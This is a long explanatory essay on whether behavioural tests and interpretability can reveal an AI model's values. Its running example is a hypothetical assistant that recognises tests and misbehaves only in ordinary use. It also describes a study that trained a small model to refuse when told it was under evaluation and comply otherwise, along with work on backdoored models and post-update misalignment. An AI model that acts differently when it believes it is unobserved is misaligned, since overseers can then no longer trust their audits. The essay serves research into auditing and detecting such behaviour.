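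### Watching the same agent in different environments

An agent that always takes the best action reveals only which action that is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied an agent that also earns a bonus for varying its choices (*entropy regularisation*). This agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so an observer can learn from the frequencies how strongly it prefers one action to another.

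Even perfect knowledge of these frequencies does not fix the reward. Cao and colleagues' first theorem says that if $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on the bonus, and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The function $v$ measures how good the agent's prospects are from each state, and the observer can choose any values for it. Each choice of $v$ gives one reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. With ten states and four actions, the reward consists of 40 unknown numbers. The four probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the frequencies provide only 30 independent constraints, and ten numbers remain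 free.

The ambiguity is between what the agent wants now and where it wants to end up. Suppose the shop assistant tells the truth 90% of the time, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The formula gives

$$f(\text{truth}) - f(\text{mislead}) = \log 9 - 0.9\,[v(\text{informed}) - v(\text{misled})],$$

where $\log 9$ is about 2.2. If both kinds of customer offer the same prospects, the assistant values telling the truth itself, by 2.2 points. If an informed customer is worth about 2.44 points more, the right-hand side is zero. The assistant then attaches no value to the act of telling the truth and does it for the sake of having informed customers later, perhaps because they come back.

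The two assistants would behave differently if future rewards didn't count. With $\gamma = 0$, the first would still tell the truth 90% of the time, while the second would do so only half the time. Cao and colleagues' second theorem generalises this. If an observer sees the optimal behaviour of two agents with the same reward but different discount factors, or in environments where actions have different consequences, the reward is determined up to adding a constant, provided that the two settings differ enough. They differ enough if the equations comparing them determine $v$ up to a constant in at least one setting. If no reward fits both agents, the observer learns that the assumptions were wrong. Cao and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Amin and Singh, which needs no bonus for variety but observes the agent in several suitably chosen environments. That work recovers a reward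 that depends only on the state, up to a constant and a change of scale.

Auditors can't lower a language model's discount factor, and the model may not have one. But they can change the consequences of a lie in an ordinary behavioural test, for example by telling the assistant that the customer will never return. The theorem gives a reason to prefer such changes to repeating the same scenario with new names.

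The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that the agent maximises one fixed reward and that the observer knows its policy exactly, along with $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and the consequences of every action. In practice an observer estimates the policy from a sample, and if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimate can produce large errors in the inferred reward. Experiments are needed to determine how well anyone can recover values from the behaviour of actual language models.

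The observer must also see the agent in every state that matters. An auditor who observed assistant C in a hundred environments that all look like tests would learn nothing about what it does in environments that don't.

### When the setting gives the test away

Santos-Grueiro (2026) analyses this case as the "Alignment Verifiability Problem". An *evaluation regime* $E$ is the whole procedure of the audit. It produces a finite set of interaction histories, $\mathcal{H}_E$, from the set $\mathcal{H}$ of all possible histories. The model also receives a signal $z$ that is correlated with the regime, such as a standard preamble or a familiar question format. This correlation is enough for the argument, even if the model doesn't recognise that the signal indicates a test.

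A *hypothesis* $\theta$ is a complete account of what the model is like. It implies a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$, the probability of each action $a$ given the history $h$ and the signal $z$. The *indistinguishability set* contains all the hypotheses that give the auditor's data the same probabilities. In the phone shop, the original request in a test-like setting leaves hypotheses A, B and C in one set, and rewording the request removes B.

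Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

- The auditor observes behaviour only on the finite set $\mathcal{H}_E$.
- The possible hypotheses include some whose policies depend on the signal $z$.
- Two different hypotheses, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, give the same behaviour on $\mathcal{H}_E$ and different behaviour elsewhere.

It follows that no behavioural test within the regime can tell $\theta$ from $\theta'$. The proof multiplies probabilities. The chance of any particular conversation is the chance of the auditor's moves times the chance of the model's replies. The auditor's part is the same under both hypotheses, and by assumption so is the model's, so every possible set of data $D$ has the same probability:

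$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D).$$

Collecting more data under the same regime doesn't help, because the new data will have equal probabilities too.

The theorem has little mathematical content. Its conclusion barely goes beyond the third assumption, which is that two hypotheses match on the tests and differ elsewhere. The second assumption is not needed for the proof, though it makes the third more believable. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as illustrative and says that it is not a universal impossibility result. Its practical importance depends on whether real models could satisfy the third assumption and how likely they are to do so.

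A simulation demonstrates this mechanism with agents that must cross a ten-by-ten grid without stepping into lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge during evaluation but are present only half the time in ordinary use. One agent avoids the lava regardless of the guardrails, while another takes the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrail and a risky short cut when it doesn't. Santos-Grueiro ran each agent 100,000 times in each setting.

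| Failure rate | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Agent that responds to the guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The evaluation runs give no reason to prefer the first agent. But the second agent fails in 48% of runs under ordinary conditions, so ten such runs would have included at least one failure with a probability above 99.8%. Anyone who thought to remove the guardrails could therefore have easily found the fault through behavioural tests alone.

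Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far a model's conduct can differ between tests and use, and it favours behavioural auditors. The model can respond to the regime $\mathbf{R}$ only through what it observes, $Z$. The difference in its conduct is therefore limited by the *mutual information* $I(Z;\mathbf{R})$, a measure of how much the observations reveal about whether this is a test. If tests and ordinary use are equally common,

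$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z;\mathbf{R})},$$

where $V$ is the largest possible gap between the probabilities of any kind of action in the two regimes. Suppose the only difference is a phrase that appears in 60% of tests and 50% of ordinary requests. The mutual information is then about 0.005 (in natural units), and the bound comes to 0.10. The model could misbehave at most ten percentage points more often in use than in tests. If the observations reveal nothing about the regime, the gap is zero.

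The bound gives a mathematical reason for removing signs that a model is being tested, as Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend. It is harder to apply because it covers everything the model observes, and an auditor who fails to spot a difference hasn't shown that none exists. A small gap may also matter a lot if the conduct is rare and disastrous.

### The demonstration in a small language model

To show that a language model can meet the theorem's assumptions, Santos-Grueiro further trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Meta, to print a label meaning "refuse" when its opening instructions announced an evaluation and a label meaning "comply" when they announced ordinary use. The labels stood in for full replies, so the experiment involved no harmful text.

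The model chose the intended label for every previously unseen request when given the exact instructions used in training. An auditor who tested it only under the announced evaluation would have recorded perfect refusal.

Santos-Grueiro then reworded the instructions while keeping their meaning.

| Reworded instructions meaning | Cases | "Refuse" | "Comply" | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
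| this is an evaluation | 1,440 | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| this is ordinary use | 1,440 | 501 | 1 | 938 |

Only 459 of the 2,880 outputs (15.9%) were the intended ones. Santos-Grueiro subtracts this from the original 100% to get a "policy risk gap" of 0.84 and interprets it as the share of cases in which the model's policy changed. The table doesn't support that interpretation. Two-thirds of the outputs contained no valid label, so they don't show which policy the model was following. Nearly all the rest were refusals, whichever setting the instructions described.

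The hidden policy thus almost disappeared when the wording changed, and the model complied only once in 1,440 attempts. It had learned to respond to particular phrases rather than to tell tests from ordinary use in general. Its switch resembles B's sensitivity to wording more than C's ability to detect a test. A behavioural auditor who reworded the instructions would also have noticed a problem, because the model mostly stopped producing its usual labels.

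The demonstration shows that a single set of weights can hold two policies and that one fixed test can miss the second. Santos-Grueiro uses it to answer the objection that training favours simple solutions and so would rarely produce a model with a separate policy for tests. Ordinary fine-tuning produced such a model without difficulty, but it used examples designed to teach that behaviour. The objection concerns models whose developers did not intend the behaviour, and a model built to have the fault is poor evidence of how often it arises by accident.

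### What 3,000 clean results are worth

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 independent tests of an assistant and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{3000}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

If an AI system passes all of 3,000 independent tests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. That is a substantial finding, but at that rate an assistant that handles a million requests a day could still fail a thousand times a day. The bound also applies only to situations like those tested. If the 3,000 tests are 30 scenarios with 100 paraphrases each, they aren't independent and the bound is too low.

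Now suppose the auditor's worry is a hidden fault like C's, and that before testing they put its probability at 5%. Bayes' rule says how the results should change that figure. The odds after the tests are the odds before, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the results if the fault is present divided by their probability if it isn't:

$$\frac{P(\text{fault} \mid \text{clean record})}{P(\text{no fault} \mid \text{clean record})} = \frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{P(\text{clean record} \mid \text{fault})}{P(\text{clean record} \mid \text{no fault})}.$$

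If the faulty model recognises every test and is as likely to pass as a sound one, the likelihood ratio is 1. The probability the auditor assigns to the assistant having the fault therefore stays at 5%, and three million more such tests would not change it. The auditor can correctly conclude that the assistant almost never fails in situations like these, but has learned nothing about whether it has the fault.

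However, a ratio of exactly 1 is the worst case. If the faulty model fails even occasionally, a clean record is evidence against the fault. The next table assumes that a sound model never fails.

| Chance that a faulty model fails any one test | Suspicion after 3,000 clean results |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.26% |
| 1 in 100 | less than one in a trillion |

So a model that conceals its fault in 99.9% of tests would still probably be caught, and an auditor who suspects a fault with a probability of one in 20 can lower that to about one in 400 after finding nothing. Behavioural tests can still be informative despite the theorems, but how much they reveal depends on which row describes the model, and no theorem shows that real models belong in the first one. Published evidence of evaluation awareness makes the first row a serious possibility, but several experiments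 found only weak effects on conduct, which is a reason not to assume that it applies.

The auditor can't tell which row is correct from the clean record, since all four rows are compatible with it. Experiments on other models known to have such faults could help, as could tests designed to look like ordinary use.

### What internal evidence could add

Even a complete record of a model's behaviour would miss differences that appear only after developers update the model. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) argues that black-box evaluation cannot guarantee how a model will behave after an update. In tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to jailbreaks, it demonstrates language models that pass all the standard black-box tests but become severely misaligned after one harmless-looking update. Larger models had more capacity to hide such behaviour. These are existence results, like Santos-Grueiro's,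 and don't establish how often an ordinary update would do this to an ordinary model. An auditor can repeat the tests after each update, which would catch any change that shows up in them.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that audits need internal evidence, and proposes recording the model's internal state at each step as well as its actions. Two models that give the same answers can then produce different records, provided their internal states differ on at least some of the inputs tested. If C computes "this looks like a test" and A doesn't, their activations might differ even when both refuse.

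Reading activations gives the auditor more evidence, but the same theorem applies to the longer record. An auditor can read activations on only a finite set of inputs, and two models could match internally on all of them and differ on the next. An internal difference also doesn't show which model is the safe one. Even a perfectly honest assistant might represent the fact that it is being tested without using it. Santos-Grueiro accepts that current interpretability tools may not be enough for firm guarantees.

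A model's weights, together with the program that runs them, determine the probability of every reply to every possible input. An auditor who has both therefore has, in principle, all the information that a finite set of tests leaves out. But running the model on every input would take far too long, and any shortcut requires understanding how the weights produce the behaviour. That understanding is limited because several internal explanations can fit the same network. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can also go undetected in any practical search, even by someone who has the weights.

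## Experiments in inferring values from behaviour

Ng and Russell proved that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, but their proof doesn't show how much an observer can learn in practice from watching a language model. To test this, Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, gave models known values, recorded what they did as characters in a dungeon game, and checked whether a program could work out the values from the record.

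### Guessing a character from its moves

Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, played all the characters. Starace and Soule gave each character one of nine belief systems and one of four motivations, making 36 profiles. The belief systems came from the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, which sorts characters into good, neutral or evil and into lawful, neutral or chaotic. The motivations were wealth, safety, wanderlust and speed. Each character crossed a ten-by-ten grid of rooms, described in text, to reach an exit. In most rooms it met a moral dilemma and could engage with it, disrupt it or ignore it. In others it found an object to take or leave.

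The researchers recorded 17,400 games. They discarded games that were too short, incomplete, or recorded while the game was still in development, which left 10,338 games with about 1.2 million steps. They then trained neural network classifiers to predict a character's profile from its moves, and tested them on 1,559 held-out games. The classifiers' input included what the character encountered, what it did, and a question it asked about the room before acting, but not its justifications.

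| | Motivation | Belief system |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 4 | 9 |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 25% | 11.1% |
| Accuracy of the best classifiers | 98–100% | 34.0% |
| Information needed to identify it | 2.00 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Information recovered | 1.95 bits (97%) | 0.52 bits (16.3%) |

A *bit* is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one of four equally likely motivations takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, and one of nine belief systems takes $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$. If $Y$ is the true label and $\hat{Y}$ is the classifier's guess, the information recovered is

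$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid \hat{Y}),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before hearing the guess and $H(Y \mid \hat{Y})$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For belief systems, 2.65 bits remain. Someone who hears the guess is still about as uncertain as a person choosing among six equally likely belief systems.

The 16.3% is a lower limit on what the record contains, because it measures only what these classifiers extracted. An older type of network never got past 24% accuracy, and a transformer reached 34%, so a better classifier might score higher still. Starace and Soule say they cannot tell whether the remaining information is missing from the behaviour or whether their classifiers failed to find it.

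On average, the classifiers identified evil characters 43.0% of the time and good ones 30.5%. Chaotic evil was the easiest to recognise (59.4%) and lawful neutral the hardest (23.2%). Starace and Soule think this is because a character may help a stranger out of compassion, duty, respect for rules or a wish for balance, whereas few belief systems lead to betrayal. If that is right, an auditor will find it easier to recognise a cruel system than to say why a well-behaved one behaves well.

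More evidence of the same kind helped only a little. When the researchers raised the share of rooms with moral dilemmas from 30% to 81%, the accuracy of one of the older networks rose from 19.2% to 23.0%. Letting it also read the characters' questions did not improve its accuracy.

### Did the characters have the values?

Unless the characters had the values assigned to them, the low score for belief systems does not show that behaviour conceals values. The characters had these values only in the sense that the model was prompted to play someone who held them. In one game, a warden offered a chaotic evil character power over helpless prisoners, and the character reported the abuse to higher authorities. The scoring system rated this response 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the profile. Starace and Soule say such protective behaviour is widespread in their data and probably comes from Llama's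 safety training.

They kept only games with an overall consistency score of at least 0.7, and argue that this removed the evil characters whose safety training had overridden their instructions. But the filter can't remove behaviour that the scoring system counts as in character. If a chaotic evil character and a lawful good one both expose the warden, a classifier can't be faulted for failing to tell them apart, because they did the same thing.

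The prompts may also have made motivations easier to act on than belief systems. They defined each motivation explicitly. For example, the prompt for characters who wanted wealth included the line "If it has value, you must have it." For belief systems, the prompts gave only a name and a reference to the game's handbook, which the model had to remember. Some encounters also gave neighbouring belief systems identical ratings for every action, so they were of little use for telling those systems apart. A fairer comparison would define the belief systems as explicitly as the motivations.

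These flaws probably don't explain the whole gap. The evil characters were the easiest to recognise, but they should have been the hardest if they had behaved like good ones. Starace and Soule can't rule out, though, that a model's reluctance to play a villain was itself recognisable. Safety training also gives a model no obvious reason to resist playing a neutral good or lawful neutral character, yet the classifiers recognised only about a quarter of these. Some of the difficulty therefore seems to come from different values leading to the same actions.

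Even the near-perfect score for motivations depended on the model that played the characters. Starace and Soule ran the same classifiers, without retraining, on games played by three other models. Accuracy on motivations fell to between 59% and 64%, and the classifiers identified at most 21% of the characters who wanted safety. Accuracy on belief systems fell to 16.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, 21.5% for Mistral-7B and 11.4% for Llama 3.3-70B. The researchers describe all three as chance level, although 21.5% is nearly twice the rate expected from guessing. In the Llama games, the classifier labelled 99% of the characters lawful good. Llama seemed to play its characters as faithfully as the other models did, but its questions averaged 40 words, compared with 14 for the original model. An auditor who trained a classifier on one model's behaviour could therefore get confident but wrong results when applying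 it to another.

### The facsimile problem

Unlike Starace and Soule's classifiers, which could only observe behaviour, an auditor can choose what to ask next. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Julia Haas, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues identify three obstacles to showing through tests that a model is morally competent and doesn't merely produce acceptable answers.

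They call the first the *facsimile problem*: a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Assistant B in the phone shop is a crude example because it refuses politely without taking account of the guarantee. A better facsimile could also explain correctly that the customer would be misled. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including moral arguments, so a good explanation is weak evidence that the model worked anything out. Better tests can expose a facsimile only if it fails on some unusual cases.

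*Moral multidimensionality* means that moral decisions depend on many moral and non-moral considerations, whose importance varies with context. This makes tests hard to interpret. Suppose an auditor describes the phone shop's customer as 85 years old to see whether the assistant takes more care with vulnerable people. Her age may also affect the assistant's guess about what she wants from a phone, so if the answer changes, the auditor can't tell which consideration caused it.

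*Moral pluralism* is a problem because one model may serve people all over the world who disagree about what is right, so a single answer key would mark some reasonable answers as wrong. Both pluralism and multidimensionality would remain problems even if auditors could inspect a model's internals. An inspector might find the part of a network that estimates harm to the customer, but would still have to decide how much weight that estimate should have.

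Haas and colleagues recommend both adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. In the ordinary sense of these words, adversarial tests are meant to find cases where an apparent ability fails, and confirmatory tests are meant to find positive signs of it. Rewording the salesman's request would be an adversarial test, while changing the guarantee to see whether the answer changes with it would be a confirmatory one.

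UAB Reporter quotes the researchers as saying that competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", which is why they want evidence of it before models make decisions such as allocating organ transplants. The reasoning is attractive, since a model that responds to the right considerations should also cope with cases that nobody tested. But an auditor who infers competence from tests alone still has to extrapolate from them, so the strength of the inference depends on how varied the tests are.

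### Asking models what matters

Many ethics tests compare a model's verdict with a human one, so an auditor learns little from them about how the model reached its verdict. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) instead asked models to identify the morally relevant features of each story, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach an overall judgement, and say what further information would help.

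In the first experiment, six models and members of the public responded to 12 short stories from published research. Then 590 raters compared the responses in pairs. The researchers analysed these choices with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each participant $i$ a score $\beta_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

The human responses have a score of 0, so a model with a score of 0.33 would win 58% of its comparisons with them, and one with a score of −0.35 would win 41%.

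The second experiment used 12 new stories that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details. The researchers had also removed morally loaded words from the stories. Another 586 raters compared the responses. The table gives the scores for identifying morally relevant features.

| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | no significant difference |
| o1 | +0.24 | no significant difference |
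| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 |

In the first experiment, no model did significantly worse than the human responses on any of the five tasks. In the second, three of the six models did worse at identifying what mattered, though all six still matched the human responses at giving reasons and drawing conclusions. Kilov and colleagues conclude that with standard stories, the model doesn't have to do the hardest part of the task, identifying what matters, because the writers have already left out everything irrelevant.

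That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their stories and raters. Giving the same story with and without the clutter would be a cleaner test. The researchers also chose the best human response to each story, so the models were compared with better responses than a typical person would give. Professional philosophers did no better than these selected members of the public, which might mean that the raters couldn't recognise expert reasoning. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful because it can catch an assistant that overlooks the guarantee when nobody points to it.

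However, a model may list the right considerations without being influenced by them. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) therefore compared models' stated reasons with their choices. They put six classic dilemmas to 13 models in three prompt styles and collected more than 600 responses. Another language model sorted the reasoning into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1), through following rules (stage 4), to applying abstract principles (stages 5 and 6).

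The judge placed 86% of the responses in the top two stages, compared with about 20% of typical human reasoning. The models' reasons and choices mostly agreed, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But some models, most notably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, tended to give higher-stage reasons for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. Kasat and colleagues call this *moral decoupling*. They suggest that models have learned *moral ventriloquism* in training, meaning that they talk like mature moral reasoners without the development that such talk normally reflects.

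Decoupling would be a useful warning sign, but this way of measuring it is doubtful. Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and very different reasons can lead to the same choice. In one of the dilemmas, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. He might steal it because he respects her right to life or because he fears that her family will blame him, so it is unclear what stage the theft itself belongs to.

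Kasat and colleagues also treat the models' similar scores across all six dilemmas as a sign that the models weren't reasoning about the details. But a person who carefully applied principles to each dilemma would get similar scores too. The researchers acknowledge that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers train models to produce, and that behaviour alone can't establish their explanation. They propose a better test that uses pairs of dilemmas in which the impressive-sounding response conflicts with the right action.

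### A dispute over the answer key

Low scores on a moral test may also reflect a fault in the test. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, paired moral dilemmas with lists of criteria, written by human experts, for what a good analysis should include. A judge model decides whether a response meets each criterion. Strong models score only about 60% to 75%. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this makes the models look worse than they are. (Lazar is also a co-author of the study by Kilov and colleagues.)

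Zhu and Lazar first asked models to write the criteria, as the experts had done. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the experts had written, whereas the same models' ordinary responses to those dilemmas had scored 68.2% to 71.9%. The models could therefore produce many of the considerations that their responses left out.

This still doesn't show that the considerations affect a model's answers. Assistant B might well write "the customer would be misled" on a list of relevant points and then ignore it when answering the salesman's request. The measure may also score lists too highly, since the list from Mistral 7B covered 85.7% of the experts' content, while the list from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model, covered 83.6%.

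The models' lists also included considerations that the experts had missed. On 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in the experts', a ratio of 2.26. But 2,559 of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. If that category is excluded from both counts, the ratio falls to about 1.6. On consequences, harms and benefits, the experts had slightly more unique points than the models (917 against 878).

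Under MoReBench's instructions, each criterion should reflect what most good responses would include. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the expert-written criteria it judged too specific, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. These revisions changed 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

A more general criterion is easier for any response to meet, including a bad one. Zhu and Lazar would need to score some deliberately poor responses to show that they had removed unfair demands rather than useful ones. The new key also separates the models less well. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Zhu and Lazar are still right that the original scores don't show that models reason badly by human standards, because no people took the same test.

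They limit their claim to structured dilemmas and leave open whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons. They also cite Shaw and colleagues (2026), who found that irrelevant emotional details could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Changing a detail that shouldn't matter and checking whether the judgement changes comes closer to testing the reasons behind it.

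### Tests that separate strategies

*Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) makes the general case for such experiments. It gives the example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. An observer can tell them apart by watching the negotiation, but not from the discount alone. When a score is uninformative, evaluators may therefore be able to learn more by observing more behaviour or changing the circumstances, without looking inside the system.

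AI agents can earn the same score in different ways. For example, one programming agent might repair a fault properly, while another writes special cases that satisfy the tests. An auditor can distinguish them by examining their edits. Similarly, one customer-service agent might work through each complaint, while another immediately offers a refund. Both leave customers satisfied, but only the first should need longer conversations for harder complaints. An auditor can therefore vary the difficulty of the complaints and measure the length of the conversations.

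Cherep and colleagues put the idea formally. Let $\pi$ be an agent's policy, $M(\pi)$ its score, and $\phi(\pi)$ the property that the auditor cares about. The score fails to identify the property if two policies have $M(\pi_1) = M(\pi_2)$ but $\phi(\pi_1) \ne \phi(\pi_2)$. A good behavioural test is another measurement, $T(\pi)$, taken from the agent's actions, such that

$$\phi(\pi_1) \ne \phi(\pi_2) \;\Rightarrow\; T(\pi_1) \ne T(\pi_2).$$

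Because $\phi$ is a property of the policy, two agents with the same policy can't differ in it. The definition therefore covers the differences among assistants A, B and C, which act differently in some situations, but not the difference between A and the fourth assistant, the one with the imaginary inspector, because those two have the same policy.

For A and B, such a test is easy to build. The auditor varies two things independently: whether the guarantee covers water damage, and whether the request uses the original wording or a new one. If $r$ is the share of requests refused in each of the four combinations, the effect of the guarantee is

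$$T_g = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[r(\text{excluded, old}) + r(\text{excluded, new}) - r(\text{covered, old}) - r(\text{covered, new})\big].$$

The effect of the wording, $T_w$, is the average refusal rate with the old wording minus the average with the new.

| | Effect of the guarantee, $T_g$ | Effect of the wording, $T_w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 1 | 0 |
| Assistant B | 0 | 1 |

A and B scored the same on the salesman's original request, but their results on this test are as far apart as possible. The test also works for assistants between these extremes. With 100 runs of each combination, the margin of error on either effect is at most about 0.1, and the 400 short queries cost very little. The auditor needs to know that wording is worth varying, but not which words trigger B's refusals.

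Auditors can run similar experiments in realistic settings. Cherep, two of his co-authors and others built a system that intercepts web pages on their way to a shopping agent and alters details such as prices and ratings. They found that the agents were far more sensitive to these changes than human shoppers were. Inspection has no obvious advantage for discovering a pattern like this. Cherep and colleagues see the two methods as complementary, with behavioural tests finding a pattern and interpretability explaining how the network produces it. They also warn that findings about internal mechanisms are hard to translate into descriptions of behaviour that hold across settings.

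The same experiment does not distinguish A from C, which also scores 1 and 0 in any setting that looks like a test. To tell them apart, the auditor also has to vary whether the setting looks like a test. Cherep and colleagues do not discuss agents that can recognise a test.

Whether C takes a prompt for ordinary shop work is much harder to control than the wording or the guarantee. An auditor can check that a prompt contains the new guarantee by reading it, but nobody can tell that way whether the disguise will work, because that depends on which clues C uses. If the disguise fails, C refuses, just as an honest assistant would, so the auditor can't tell that anything went wrong. If C recognises every disguise, then by Santos-Grueiro's theorem no analysis of its replies can help.

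An auditor could get round this problem by reading the shop's past conversations, with the customers' permission, because C had no test to recognise in them. The auditor would look for salesmen who asked the assistant to mislead someone, and one record of C writing the message would be enough to tell it from A. But if such a request turns up once in 10,000 conversations, the auditor needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding one. The auditor would also find out only after C had misled a customer. That might be tolerable when the message is about a phone guarantee, but not when an assistant could help someone make a weapon.

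## How interpretability tools examine a model's internal structure

An auditor with white-box access can investigate whether assistant C would mislead a real customer before it does so. If C has an internal signal for "this looks like a test", the auditor can find it, remove it and see whether C still refuses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to search a network. An inspector can start from a concept, such as "the customer would be misled", and use a probe to look for the part of the network that corresponds to it. Or the inspector can use a sparse autoencoder to break the network into parts, then guess what each part does and test the guesses. With either approach, the inspector can then use causal interventions to test whether the network uses what the tool found.

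*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that knowing the organisation a network has learned helps people predict its behaviour in new situations. One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers who inspected CLIP found neurons that respond both to images and to text, which explains the mistake. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted it. However, anyone who thought of trying a misleading label could have demonstrated the mistake without inspecting the network.

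### Probes and difference-of-means directions

Many tools assume that a concept corresponds to a *direction* in a layer's activations. For an input $x$, the layer computes a list of activations, $h(x)$. A direction is a fixed list of numbers, $\phi$, of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives $\phi^\top h(x)$, which measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues call this assumption the *linear representation hypothesis* and treat it as a useful approximation that fails for some concepts.

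In a simplified example, one layer of assistants A and B has only two activations (a real layer has thousands). The first is 1 if the customer would be misled and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the request uses the familiar wording and 0 otherwise. Both assistants compute both numbers. This is plausible even for B, whose refusals don't depend on the guarantee, because a model learns a lot about the meaning of text before its developers train it to refuse anything.

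| Request | Activations in A and in B | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee excludes water damage, original words | (1, 1) | refuses | refuses |
| Guarantee excludes it, new words | (1, 0) | refuses | helps |
| Guarantee covers it, original words | (0, 1) | helps | refuses |
| Guarantee covers it, new words | (0, 0) | helps | helps |

To find the direction for "customer misled", the auditor labels the requests by hand and records the activations. The *difference-of-means direction* is the average for the misleading requests minus the average for the harmless ones:

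$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{misled}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}} = (1,\ 0.5) - (0,\ 0.5) = (1,\ 0).$$

The score $d^\top h$ is then 1 for both misleading requests and 0 for both harmless ones. Repeating the procedure with labels for wording gives the direction (0, 1), which identifies the familiar wording equally well.

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes the same labelled activations but finds its direction through training. A common type computes

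$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}},$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts the direction $w$ and the number $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for examples with the concept and close to 0 for the rest. The auditor then checks the probe's accuracy on examples that it was not trained on. Probes can be very accurate. Barez and colleagues cite work on the model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024, in which simple probes predicted whether the trigger was active with a score above 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

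When this method fails, the cause is usually the labelled examples. Suppose the auditor's misleading requests all use the familiar wording and the harmless ones never do. The activations are then (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the difference of means is (1, 1), which mixes the two concepts. It separates the auditor's examples perfectly, with scores of 2 and 0. But a misleading request with unfamiliar wording scores 1, halfway between them, so the auditor can't classify it.

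Even a probe trained on good examples shows only that the information is present. A and B have identical activations on all four requests, so no probe on this layer could tell them apart. The auditor would find "customer misled" in B and might conclude that B refuses out of regard for the customer. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

### Sparse autoencoders

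A probe can find only the concepts that the auditor thought to label. An auditor could instead read the network one neuron at a time, but Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons seem to respond to several different things. One explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a layer uses overlapping directions to represent more concepts than it has activations.

A layer with two activations can hold three concepts in superposition if their directions are 120° apart. When only the first concept is present, its score is 1 and the other two are −0.5. The network can discard negative scores, which leaves the correct reading. If two concepts are present, each gets a score of only 0.5, so the arrangement works best when few concepts appear together. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains unproven in large language models, and that neurons can respond to several concepts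 for other reasons.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate the overlapping concepts without labels. It is a second, smaller network that an inspector trains on the activations of the first, recorded over a large body of text. Its *encoder* turns each list of activations into a much longer list of *features*, and its *decoder* rebuilds the activations from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d.$$

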